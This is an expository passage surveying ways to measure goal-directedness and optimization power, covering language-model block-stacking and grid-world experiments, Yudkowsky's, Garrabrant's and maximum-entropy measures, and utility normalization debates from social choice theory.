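GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀]).

Here R is the total reward on a task and E is its expected value. π is the model's policy, and π₀ chooses actions uniformly at random. The maximum is over all policies π* that have the model's level of the relevant capabilities. A GD of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly. A value above 1 means the evaluators have underestimated those abilities.

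They gave the models tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters tall:

- *Information gathering:* Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.
- *Cognitive effort:* Given the exact heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
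- *Plan and execute:* Build those two towers step by step. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and there is a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appears in the model's input.
- *Combined task:* Do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. For information gathering, they asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of this kind to the true heights, picked the two blocks that looked tallest and recorded the tower's true height. The average height over 10,000 runs was the target, and the baseline came from picking two blocks at random.

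With three blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimeters and the tallest pair averages 16.25. Suppose a model's measuring skill should allow it to reach 16, but it reaches 15.8. Its GD is 0.8/1 = 0.80, whereas measured against a perfect builder it would score 0.8/1.25 = 0.64. Because the distance between the random and best results is small, an error of one millimeter in the model's average result would change its GD by 0.1.

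In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all now superseded: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. They ran each model 30 times per task and subtask for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on information gathering and the combined task were within the margin of error.

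The models fell short mostly because they measured too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a suboptimal pair of towers anyway.

The GD scores differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high GD because they built towers about as well as expected from their separate tests. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building when that was the only task, but no better than the other models at the full task, so their GD was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that GD reflects a stable property of a model.

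Everitt and colleagues checked two other explanations. Long inputs can make language models perform worse, so the team led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so input length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. The team also told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on the information-gathering task. Its results improved but stayed far below what its abilities should have allowed.

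The main weakness is how Everitt and colleagues estimate the target, because testing subtasks separately doesn't measure the ability to combine them. They reply that in the logs, the models nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed, though on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The method also assumes that short tasks require less motivation than long ones. If a model instead makes half an effort on everything, it lowers its own target and can still score 1.

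*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a related problem for goals that a system can't influence. If pursuing a goal means doing as well as one can, then every system fully pursues all such goals. For these goals, the target in the formula for GD equals the baseline, so the score is zero divided by zero. The formula therefore works only for goals that the system can affect, and it becomes unreliable if the system can affect them only slightly.

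### Mistakes made on a wrong map

A system can also fail because it misperceives its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that ability confounds behavioral measures, because a system that keeps failing may be pursuing its goal but unable to reach it. Everitt and colleagues allow for this by testing abilities separately, while Arghal and colleagues examine the model's internal representation of its situation.

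Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through square grids with 7 to 15 cells per side to reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid as text. They then trained a small neural network, called a *probe*, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. Its reconstruction of walls was imprecise, but its best estimates of the positions of the model and the goal were less than two cells off on average.

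On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map, which shows the grid as the model represented it. By this measure, more than half of the mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

That figure is probably too high. The model has only four moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some wrong moves will be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. Averaged over grid sizes, the model's moves were optimal 87% of the time on the real grid but only 82.5% of the time on the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction must contain errors that did not guide the model. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered all layers at once, so they have not shown that the decoded map causes the moves.

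We have already lowered the target to allow for what is physically possible and for the system's skill. Judging the system by its own map lowers the target again. Each time, we excuse another cause of failure, and the score rises. If we excused every cause, the target would be whatever the system actually did, and every system that beat its baseline would score 1.

Some of the model's mistakes are hard to excuse in this way. In one set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless and the task easier, but the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect it had learned from games in its training data that keys lead to progress. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, so a score based only on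 reaching the goal would barely reflect the detours.

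## Measures that need no utility scale

The range, the standard deviation and the distance to a target are all units of utility, and anyone who uses one has to justify that choice. Some researchers avoid the choice by measuring how improbable a result is, or how well a goal predicts what a system does. Both quantities are measured in bits, and multiplying the utilities by 100 doesn't change them.

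### Bits of optimization

The best-known proposal is from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs only a ranking of the outcomes and a default probability distribution over them. We add up the default probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the one the system achieved, then take the negative base-2 logarithm. If that total is one in four, the system scores 2 bits, and if it is one in a million, the system scores about 19.9. If a system's results vary, we average the bits over the distribution of outcomes it achieves.

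Each of A's two good outcomes is worth 1 bit, because the default does that well half the time. Its bad outcomes are worth 0 bits, because every outcome is at least that good. A succeeds 95% of the time, so it scores 0.95. For B, an on-time parcel is worth 2 bits and one that arrives an hour late is worth 1, so B scores 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75. B scores much higher than A here, although A scored higher under range normalization.

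Bits depend on how rare a result is, not on how much it matters. In Yudkowsky's example, a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and we don't know which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position counts as 1 bit, the same as one of A's wins. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that we needn't fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that the gain in such a case is small because the problem leaves little room for improvement.

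Bits also don't measure how hard a result is to compute. Another commenter compared subtracting two numbers with finding true-or-false values that give a logical formula the desired result. We can set up the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and solving either then counts as the same number of bits. But any calculator can subtract, while nobody knows a fast general method for the second problem.

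A system that leaves the default unchanged also has an average above zero, 0.5 bits for A's default and 0.85 for B's. Subtracting these amounts gives A 0.45 and B 0.90, but the scores are still sensitive to ties. If one of A's two wins had a utility of 10.0001 instead of 10, that win would score 2 bits and A's average before subtraction would rise from 0.95 to 1.425, even though A behaves as before and doesn't favor the better win. Part of B's lead over A therefore comes from B's goal having fewer ties.

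### Expected utility can rise while bits fall

Suppose a goal has three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4. The default has an expected utility of 2.33 and averages 0.72 bits. A system that always produces the middle outcome raises expected utility to 3 but scores only 0.58 bits, because two outcomes in three are at least that good. A system that flips a coin between the worst and the best lowers expected utility to 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

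A system that maximizes its expected utility will sometimes reject the gamble that yields the most bits on average, because averaging bits amounts to using a different utility function. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, and the system's utility for the middle one is 75% of the way from worst to best. Measured in bits, the middle outcome is only 37% of the way.

Altair answers that expected utility was the wrong thing to measure. In *mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Altair had worried about ignoring the sizes of utilities, because two systems could achieve equally good results and get the same number of bits even if one of them missed far better results within its reach. Altair later changed position. *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023) defines optimization as moving up an ordering of states, which is "emphatically not a utility function".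 Agents need utilities to choose between gambles, but Altair's definition also covers natural selection and a probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater, neither of which weighs gambles.

Altair's draft therefore assigns bits to single states and measures the change from one state to another. For example, if three coins are tossed and more heads is better, four of the eight possible results have at least two heads, so two heads is worth 1 bit. Only one result has three heads, so three heads is worth 3 bits. Turning over the last tail therefore adds 2 bits. These changes add up along any path, and staying in the same state scores zero.

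The trouble starts when results depend on chance. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) compares two systems that face four outcomes:

- The first achieves the best outcome half the time and the third-best half the time.
- The second achieves the second-best outcome 99% of the time and the worst 1% of the time.

An ordering of outcomes isn't enough to rank these two systems. Measuring optimization in bits does rank them, but the result depends on the default probabilities. If all four outcomes are equally likely by default, the first system scores higher, with 1.21 bits to the second's 0.99. If the default probabilities from best to worst are 0.20, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.25, the second scores higher, with 1.98 bits to the first's 1.37. The default probabilities set the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, which the ordering left out, so the ordering has in effect become a value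 function again.

*Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki entry that defines optimization in terms of orderings, acknowledges that comparing how strongly two systems optimize typically takes more structure, such as a probability measure or a utility function. Altair's view is a reasonable account of what optimization is, but it doesn't help us compare A and B, whose outcomes both depend partly on chance.

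Yudkowsky suggested a version that handles chance. It ranks whole plans by expected utility and measures how unlikely a random plan is to do as well. Rescaling utilities doesn't change the ranking, and a plan with higher expected utility never gets a lower score. But the measure requires weights on plans, and the scores depend on them. If A and B could each choose any distribution over their four outcomes, and all distributions counted equally, one plan in 138 would match A's and one in 640 would match B's, giving scores of 7.1 and 9.3 bits. If each plan had to bring about one of the four outcomes for certain, the scores would be 1 and 2 bits.

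### The smallest change that does as well

Garrabrant's measure starts from the idea that a system deserves credit only for changes that its result required. It measures change by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another:

D(p‖p′) = the sum over all outcomes x of p(x)·log₂(p(x)/p′(x)).

The score is the smallest divergence from the default distribution p among all distributions p′ whose expected utility is at least as high as the system achieved. If the system lowered expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest divergence from the achieved distribution needed to restore the default's expected utility.

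To match A's expected utility of 9.5, a distribution must give the two good outcomes a total probability of 0.95. The smallest change that does so splits this evenly between them, and splits the remaining 0.05 evenly between the two bad outcomes. A does exactly that, so its score is

0.5 × log₂(0.25/0.025) + 0.5 × log₂(0.25/0.475) = 1.66 − 0.46 = 1.20 bits.

For B, minimizing the divergence with an expected utility of 9.5 gives

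p′(x) = p(x) / (1 + b·(9.5 − u(x))),

and the probabilities sum to 1 when b is about 1.42.

| Parcel | Default | What B achieves | Smallest change that does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 0.25 | 0 | 0.017 |
| A day late | 0.25 | 0 | 0.042 |
| An hour late | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.080 |
| On time | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.861 |

B's score is 1.57 bits, the divergence of the last column from the default. B's own distribution is infinitely far from the default, because the formula divides by B's zero probability of losing a parcel. This doesn't raise B's score, since a planner that lost a few parcels but delivered more on time would have met B's goal equally well.

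Only expected utilities determine which distributions qualify, so the unit of utility doesn't affect the score. The score also rises whenever expected utility does, unlike Yudkowsky's bits. However, it doesn't meet the linearity requirement. If we flip a coin to decide whether to run A or leave the default alone, the success rate is 72.5% and the score is 0.16 bits, far less than half of A's 1.20 bits. Garrabrant's measure therefore isn't an average of scores for single outcomes, so it resembles an entropy with no underlying measure of each outcome's information.

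### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott and colleagues start from behavior. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, works in three steps:

1. For every level of expected utility that a system could attain, find the most random policy that attains it. In a single decision, this policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β·u), where u is the option's expected utility. The *rationality parameter* β is 0 for random choice, large for nearly optimal choice and negative for a policy that favors bad options.
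2. Pick the β whose policy best predicts what the system does.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the system's choices, and subtract the same average for uniformly random choice.

In the paper's example, a mouse walks toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the utilities are +1 for cheese and −1 for none. The model's odds of walking toward the cheese are e^β to e^(−β), which match the mouse's odds of 4 to 1 when β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The difference is the 0.19 nats mentioned earlier, or 0.28 bits.

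Doubling the utilities halves the best β to 0.35. Since the model uses only the product β·u, its predictions and score don't change. The best β always compensates in this way because the fitting procedure raises β if the system achieves more expected utility than the model does, lowers it if the system achieves less, and stops when the two are equal. Like the k of Cross and colleagues, β is useless for comparing systems with different goals. The best β is 0.29 for A and 0.76 for B, but multiplying B's utilities by 100 cuts B's β to 0.0076.

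If each system picks outcomes directly, A is like a mouse that finds the cheese 95% of the time, so it scores 0.71 bits. The best model based on B's goal predicts that B delivers 78.9% of parcels on time, 17.3% an hour late and 3.8% a day late, and loses 0.04%, which gives B a score of 1.11 bits. A model that used B's exact frequencies would score 1.19 bits, so B's goal accounts for nearly everything predictable about its choices.

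In this simple setting the measure is closely related to Garrabrant's. The most random policy with a given expected utility is also the one closest to uniformly random choice, so the score is the smallest possible D(p′‖p), with the two distributions in the opposite order. The order makes a large difference for nearly perfect systems, as we can see by varying A's success rate:

| A's success rate | Yudkowsky's bits | Garrabrant's measure | Maximum entropy measure, in bits |
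|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 3.98 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite | 1 |

Anyone who thinks the last few percentage points of success are the hardest will prefer Garrabrant's measure, because each tenfold cut in failures adds about 1.66 bits. But it can't distinguish between goals that systems achieve perfectly. A system that always wins a coin toss and one that always picks the right option out of a million both score infinity.

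The maximum entropy measure also avoids a statistical objection to Yudkowsky's bits. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that counting every outcome "at least as good" resembles a p-value and can mislead in the same way. If we know that any optimizer in some setting would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would rarely produce one that high. MacDermott and colleagues compare how well two hypotheses predict what happened, so their score measures how strongly the evidence favors pursuit of a goal over random action.

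### What the experiments found

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff along the top row, while wind pushes it an extra square upward 30% of the time. The agent's reward is +10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

In the first experiment, the agent followed a good policy but took random actions a fixed share of the time. It scored 2.4 on the true goal, in natural-logarithm units, when that share was 10%, 0.20 at 50%, and almost zero at 80%. In the second experiment, the agent acted optimally, and its scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 as the goal grew from one square to four. MacDermott and colleagues explain the overall decline by saying that when more policies do well on a goal, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate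 optimization. The rise from 16.8 to 18.9 doesn't fit this explanation, and they do not discuss it.

The gap between 37.8 for an optimal policy and 2.4 for one with 10% random actions is surprisingly large. A likely reason is that random actions are as common beside the cliff, where they are very harmful, as anywhere else. A noisily optimal policy makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, so no single β fits both kinds well. The score therefore depends on both how much a system achieves and whether its mistakes follow the pattern the model assumes.

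Researchers can also use the measure when they don't know a system's goal, by searching over candidate utility functions. In CliffWorld, a small neural network represented the candidates. The agent with 10% random actions scored 26.1, and the optimal agents scored between 32 and 36 for every goal size. With the larger goals, the optimal agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained their behavior better than the true one. The search can miss the best candidate, so its results are lower bounds. For the one-square goal, it found a score of only 34.3, compared with 37.8 for the true goal.

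In theory, the search doesn't need to extend far into the future. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, it must appear at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's.

### A minimizer scores as high as a maximizer

Because β can be negative, the measure gives the same score for a goal and its opposite. B still scores 1.11 bits when we measure its deliveries against the goal of the saboteur who wants parcels lost, since a policy that avoids what the saboteur wants predicts B just as well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this as a measure of how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident. They also offer a simple repair, which is needed to measure how hard a system optimizes *for* a goal. The score becomes negative whenever the system does worse than random, so B would score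 −1.11 bits on the saboteur's goal.

Other limits are harder to remove. The highest possible score is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, so longer tasks allow higher scores. Computing the score requires running many policies in the system's environment, which may be infeasible for complex tasks. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different places. If we allow enough utility functions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes.

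Simpler measures of behavior also don't depend on the unit of utility. Arghal and colleagues report the share of moves that are optimal and a statistical distance between the model's policy and the optimal one. Multiplying the utilities by 100 doesn't change which moves are optimal. But a slightly wasteful step counts as much as a disastrous one. Accuracy also fell as the grids grew larger and had more obstacles, so comparing two systems this way requires equally difficult tasks.

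Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a random reward function and then a nearly optimal policy for it, and the second picks a policy at random. A system's score is the probability of its policy under the first method divided by the probability under the second. They estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart, so a policy that the classifier assigns a 90% probability of coming from the first method scores 0.9/0.1 = 9. In small simulated worlds with ten states, the most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies seldom do. The measure tests whether a system pursues *some* goal, not how hard it pursues a particular one, and its results depend on how the random rewards are drawn.

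### Two hybrids that fail

Yudkowsky's bits don't reflect the sizes of utilities, and an obvious fix is to weight outcomes by utility. The researchers who proved the theorem about the six requirements had earlier tried this. They measured each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, calculated what fraction of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and took the negative logarithm of that fraction.

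Rescaling the utilities or adding a constant doesn't change the result, but the measure fails badly on A. All of A's default expected utility comes from its two good outcomes, so the fraction is 1 and a win is worth 0 bits. A scores 0 whether it wins 95% of the time, always or never, while B scores 1.05.

Impossible outcomes also affect the score. If we add to both goals a crash worth −90 that has no chance of happening, A's score rises from 0 to 0.88 and B's from 1.05 to 1.69. A worse crash pushes the scores closer to Yudkowsky's bits, 0.95 and 1.75, because the differences among the real outcomes become negligible next to their distance from the crash. The researchers rejected the measure because they thought a terrible enough impossible outcome could push any score toward zero. They were wrong about the direction, but the defect is just as serious, since the worst imaginable outcome determines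 how much the utilities count.

The other hybrid converts utility into description length. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, showed in 2021 that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to making the world easier to describe in a suitable code. We give each outcome a probability proportional to 2^u(x) and use the most efficient code for those probabilities, so better outcomes have shorter descriptions. For B, describing an on-time parcel takes 0.39 bits, one an hour late 2.39, one a day late 4.39 and a lost one 10.39. B reduces the average length from 4.39 bits under the default to 0.89.

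B saves 3.5 bits and A saves 4.5, each equal to the system's gain in utility. If we multiply B's utilities by 100, B saves 350 bits for the same deliveries. Translating utility into bits is mathematically correct, but the number of bits still equals the raw gain, so it can't be used to compare goals.

*A conversion between utility and information* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) requires rewards to be real numbers, to add up across events, and to be higher for events that the system makes more probable. These conditions imply that the reward of an event is k times the logarithm of its probability, where k sets the unit of reward and can be any positive number. Conversely, any list of utilities with an upper limit can be turned into probabilities in infinitely many ways, one for each positive value of a multiplier α. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) describes α as a conversion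 factor between utilities and information.

Wentworth's translation uses the same conversion factor for every system, so the number of bits depends on the arbitrary unit of utility. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by fitting the factor to each system's behavior, but they give up linearity.

### What takes the place of the unit

B scores higher than A on all three remaining measures (1.75 to 0.95, 1.57 to 1.20 and 1.11 to 0.71). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three rely on the same assumption that each system's four outcomes are equally likely by default.

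Suppose B's company already delivers 70% of its parcels on time, with the other three outcomes at 10% each. If we use this distribution as B's default, B's Yudkowsky score falls from 1.75 to 0.47 and its Garrabrant score from 1.57 to 0.20. Both scores are now lower than A's, although neither system has changed.

The maximum entropy measure has no separate default, but it compares every system with uniformly random choice, so the list of options affects the score as a default would. If A chose among 98 losing moves and two winning ones, instead of two of each, and still won 95% of the time, its score would rise from 0.71 to 5.1 bits. That increase is right only if the extra losing moves are real alternatives rather than finer descriptions of the same two mistakes.

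Altair accepts this dependence and lets the observer choose the default. For a rocket that carries samples home from another planet, the observer could treat every location in space as equally likely, or only the paths that the rocket's fuel allows. The second choice makes a safe return less surprising, so it counts for fewer bits. Yudkowsky notes that people often use their own ability as the default without realizing it, so a solution that any human would find obvious seems to require no optimization, even if a chimpanzee could never find it.

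*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioral and internal measures both depend on assumptions. The examples of A and B support a narrower conclusion, that each of these measures gives everyone the same score once they agree on the outcomes, their order or relative utilities, and the default or options. People can sometimes check the default probabilities or the list of options against data, as the company can with its delivery records, but no such records exist for the unit of a utility function.

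## Which outcomes count, and with what weights

The list of outcomes matters just as much for scores that do use a unit of utility. Adding a crash that never happens cut B's range-normalized score to a tenth, and listing on-time delivery twice lowered B's baseline-normalized score. Anyone who sets a unit has to decide which outcomes it covers and how much each one counts.

Economists distinguish the *menu*, the options available now, from the *setting*, all the options that could be available in situations of that kind. For a delivery planner with two working vans, the menu contains the routes those vans can drive today. The setting also contains the options the planner would have on days with ten vans or none.

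### The menu or the setting

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, the economists Philipp Peitler and Karl Schlag show how the choice between the two follows from a view about what may influence a group's decision. They start with five conditions on how a group ranks the gambles over its menu:

- The ranking satisfies the conditions for expected utility.
- If every member likes one gamble at least as much as another, so does the group. If some member also strictly prefers it, so does the group.
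- The ranking stays the same if members swap preferences with each other.
- Preferences about options outside the menu don't affect the ranking.
- Removing an option from the menu doesn't affect the ranking of the others.

No rule meets all five conditions. Peitler and Schlag keep the first three and weaken one of the last two. They call an option *comparable* to a set of options if each person finds it exactly as good as some gamble over the set. The gamble can differ from person to person, so an option is comparable if nobody ranks it above their best or below their worst option in the set.

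The first theorem keeps the fourth condition and weakens the fifth, so that only removing comparable options has to leave the ranking unchanged. The group must then add up utilities that run from 0 to 1 over the menu. The second theorem keeps the fifth condition and weakens the fourth, so that the group only has to ignore preferences about comparable options outside the menu. The group must then add up utilities that run from 0 to 1 over the whole setting. Both proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for a group of n members. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also meet the conditions.

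A group of two, Alice and Bob, is enough to show the main idea of the proof. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose we add one option that is best for Alice and worst for Bob, and another that is best for Bob and worst for Alice. The two options are mirror images, so the group must be indifferent between them. But the first is worth Alice's weight to the group and the second is worth Bob's, so the weights are equal. Both new options are comparable to the original menu, so adding them didn't change the ranking, and the weights must have been equal before they were added.

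Dhillon and Mertens call an option redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and the same gamble over the other options. Requiring only that redundant options leave the weights unchanged would not be enough here. In Peitler and Schlag's counterexample, each person's weight is their utility + 1 at the gamble that maximizes the product of everyone's (utility + 1). Adding a redundant option never changes these weights, but adding a comparable one can.

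### Five children and two options

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, gives an example of what a ranking leaves out. Someone has to choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x and one prefers y, so x looks better. Then a messenger explains that the four children get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has an illness that will kill her under x and that doctors will cure under y. No child's preference has changed, but Pearce now chooses y.

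Peitler and Schlag represent the missing information with four options that aren't on the menu. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. If we normalize over the menu, x gets 1 point from each of the first four children and y gets 1 point from the fifth, so x wins by 4 to 1. If we normalize over the setting, which includes these four options, each child's own death is worth 0 and 1,001 toys are worth 1. A thousand toys might then be worth 0.999, so y wins by about 5 points to 4.

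This is a good argument for looking beyond the menu, but it doesn't show that the range over the setting measures how much is at stake. Pearce notes that the fifth child might be so depressed that she barely prefers life to death. If life and death were still her best and worst outcomes, range normalization would give her preference the same weight as before.

The choice of outcomes also affects more ordinary decisions. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a monopolist with no production costs can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. With separate prices, students get $10,000 of value beyond what they pay and adults get $61,250. With a single price, students get $2,500 and adults get $80,000. The single price gives the larger total in dollars, $82,500 compared with $71,250. But if utilities are normalized over every price from zero up, the single price lowers each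 student's utility from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises each adult's only from 0.25 to 0.33. With equally many students and adults, separate prices are then better, while normalizing over only these two options gives a tie, because each person counts as one vote for the option they prefer.

Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu for bargaining, where a fair compromise depends on what the parties can achieve together, and the setting for public policy, where governments make many yes-or-no decisions that should be consistent. They recommend choosing only between these two rules, because a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any decision. The same danger exists for measures of optimization if the people who build a system also choose the outcomes on its scale.

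### Counting only undominated outcomes

As a compromise, Gonczarowski and Segev propose measuring each person's utility range over only the options on the Pareto frontier, leaving out the *dominated* options, which are not on it. They add up everyone's utilities on the resulting scale and define an option's inefficiency as its shortfall from the highest possible total, divided by the number of people.

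Most work on relative utilitarianism only ranks options, but theirs aims for numbers that are comparable between problems. One of their six axioms applies the linearity requirement from the theorem on optimization to inefficiency, so a gamble's inefficiency is the average of its outcomes' inefficiencies. Under another, removing options doesn't change the differences in inefficiency among the rest, as long as each person's best option and worst undominated option stay as good for that person as before. Under the other four, inefficiency falls when someone gains and nobody loses, it doesn't depend on who is who, differences in inefficiency stay the same when we combine several copies of a problem, and every problem has an option with zero inefficiency.

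Gonczarowski and Segev use the measure to evaluate a common method of allocating objects without money, in which people take turns in random order and each picks their favorite remaining object. The method's expected inefficiency is at most 0.693, regardless of the number of people or their preferences. No method that uses only people's rankings of the objects can guarantee an expected inefficiency below 0.5 − 1/n for n people, so for large groups no such method can improve on this one's worst case by more than 28%.

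Leaving out dominated options answers Arrow's complaint that irrelevant options can reverse a choice, but it can also discard useful information. A terrible option that nobody would choose can show how little some people have at stake in the choice between the others, which mattered in the kindergarten example. Suppose we add a single option to x and y, in which all five children die. Everyone likes y better, so the new option is dominated. If we count it, it becomes the worst outcome for the first four children, the difference between 1,000 and 1,001 toys shrinks to almost nothing on their normalized scales, and y wins. If we leave it out, each child's range again runs from x to y, and x wins by 4 to 1.

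The range over undominated outcomes is zero for a single goal, but *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* suggests a similar rule for an agent that is unsure which of several goals is its own. The agent ignores strategies that are dominated given all of those goals. We could apply this rule to B by adding a second goal, but B's score would depend on which goal we added. If the second goal is to use little fuel, leaving the vans in the depot is undominated, since nothing uses less. Punctuality then has its full range of 10, and B scores 0.35. If the second goal is instead to use little fuel per delivered parcel, and the plan that uses the least per parcel delivers everything a day late, punctuality ranges only from 6 to 10 and B scores 0.875.

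### Rankings that go in circles

Normalizing over the menu sets a new unit for every decision. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls this *narrow* normalization, as opposed to *broad* normalization, which sets one unit for all the decisions a person might face. Lockhart's principle is narrow, and MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove that its cycles can arise under every narrow rule based on a statistic such as the range or the standard deviation.

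With only two options, each theory in effect casts one vote, weighted by credence. The proof uses three theories:

| Option | Theory R (credence 0.4) | Theory S (credence 0.3) | Theory T (credence 0.3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Theories with 70% of the credence rank Y above X, 70% rank Z above Y, and 60% rank X above Z. A person who followed these votes would swap X for Y, Y for Z, and Z for X again. If we instead set the units once over all three options, with equal weights, all the theories get the same unit, because each assigns the values 0, 1 and 2. The totals then rank Z first and X last. X beat Z in the vote only because the vote didn't account for the difference between them being twice as large under R as under S or T.

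To normalize broadly, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord average the range or variance over all the sets of options a person might face, weighting each set by how likely it is. They keep the sets separate, rather than putting all conceivable options into one set as Sepielli suggested, because some theories value an option partly by what else is available. In Sen's example, a polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take one if there are two.

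They admit that this is hard to use, since you have to know roughly where an option stands among all possible options. They accept this because they want the standard that makes a decision right, which doesn't have to be a practical method for making decisions. This defense doesn't work for a measure of optimization, which someone has to calculate.

Cycles can also appear when evaluators scale their scores to the systems they are comparing. Suppose tasks R, S and T count for 40%, 30% and 30% of the overall score. An evaluator who compares systems X, Y and Z two at a time, giving 1 to the better system on each task and 0 to the worse, can find that Y beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z.

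Testing all three systems together gives a consistent ranking, but adding another system can change it. When each task is scaled from its worst result to its best, X scores 0.45, Y 0.50 and Z 0.55. If a fourth system gets 8 on task R and 0 on the other two, the range on R grows from 2 to 8, which shrinks the differences among the original three on that task. Their scores become 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, so their order reverses even though their own results haven't changed.

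The smallest possible menu for a single system contains only the default and the outcome the system achieves. On this menu, A's range is 4.5 and B's is 3.5. These ranges equal their gains, so both score exactly 1, as would any system that did even slightly better than its default.

### Duplicates and irrelevant details

Even after we agree on what can happen, we can describe it in different ways. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong checks whether five units depend on the description, calculating each one over the policies an agent could follow:

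| Unit | Same for a goal and its opposite? | Unaffected by duplicate policies? | Unaffected by irrelevant details? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average to best (mean-max) | No | No | Yes |
| Worst to average (mean-min) | No | No | Yes |
| Standard deviation | Yes | No | No |
| Mean absolute difference | Yes | No | No |

The last column matters most to Armstrong because the world is full of details that are irrelevant to every goal, like the ink color that lowered the standard deviation over policies in the earlier example. If such a detail lowered every goal's unit by the same factor, the goals would keep their relative weights, but the factor can differ between goals.

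Suppose a machine will face one of two situations with equal probability. Only goal G matters in the first and only goal H in the second, and in each the machine chooses between options worth 0 and 10 to the relevant goal. Over the machine's four policies, the expected value of each goal has a standard deviation of 2.5. Now suppose that in the second situation the machine also sees a light that is red or blue with equal probability. It can base its choice on the color, so it has eight policies, and H's standard deviation falls to 1.77 while G's stays at 2.5. Dividing each goal by its standard deviation now gives H 41% more weight relative to G than before, even though the light is irrelevant to both goals.

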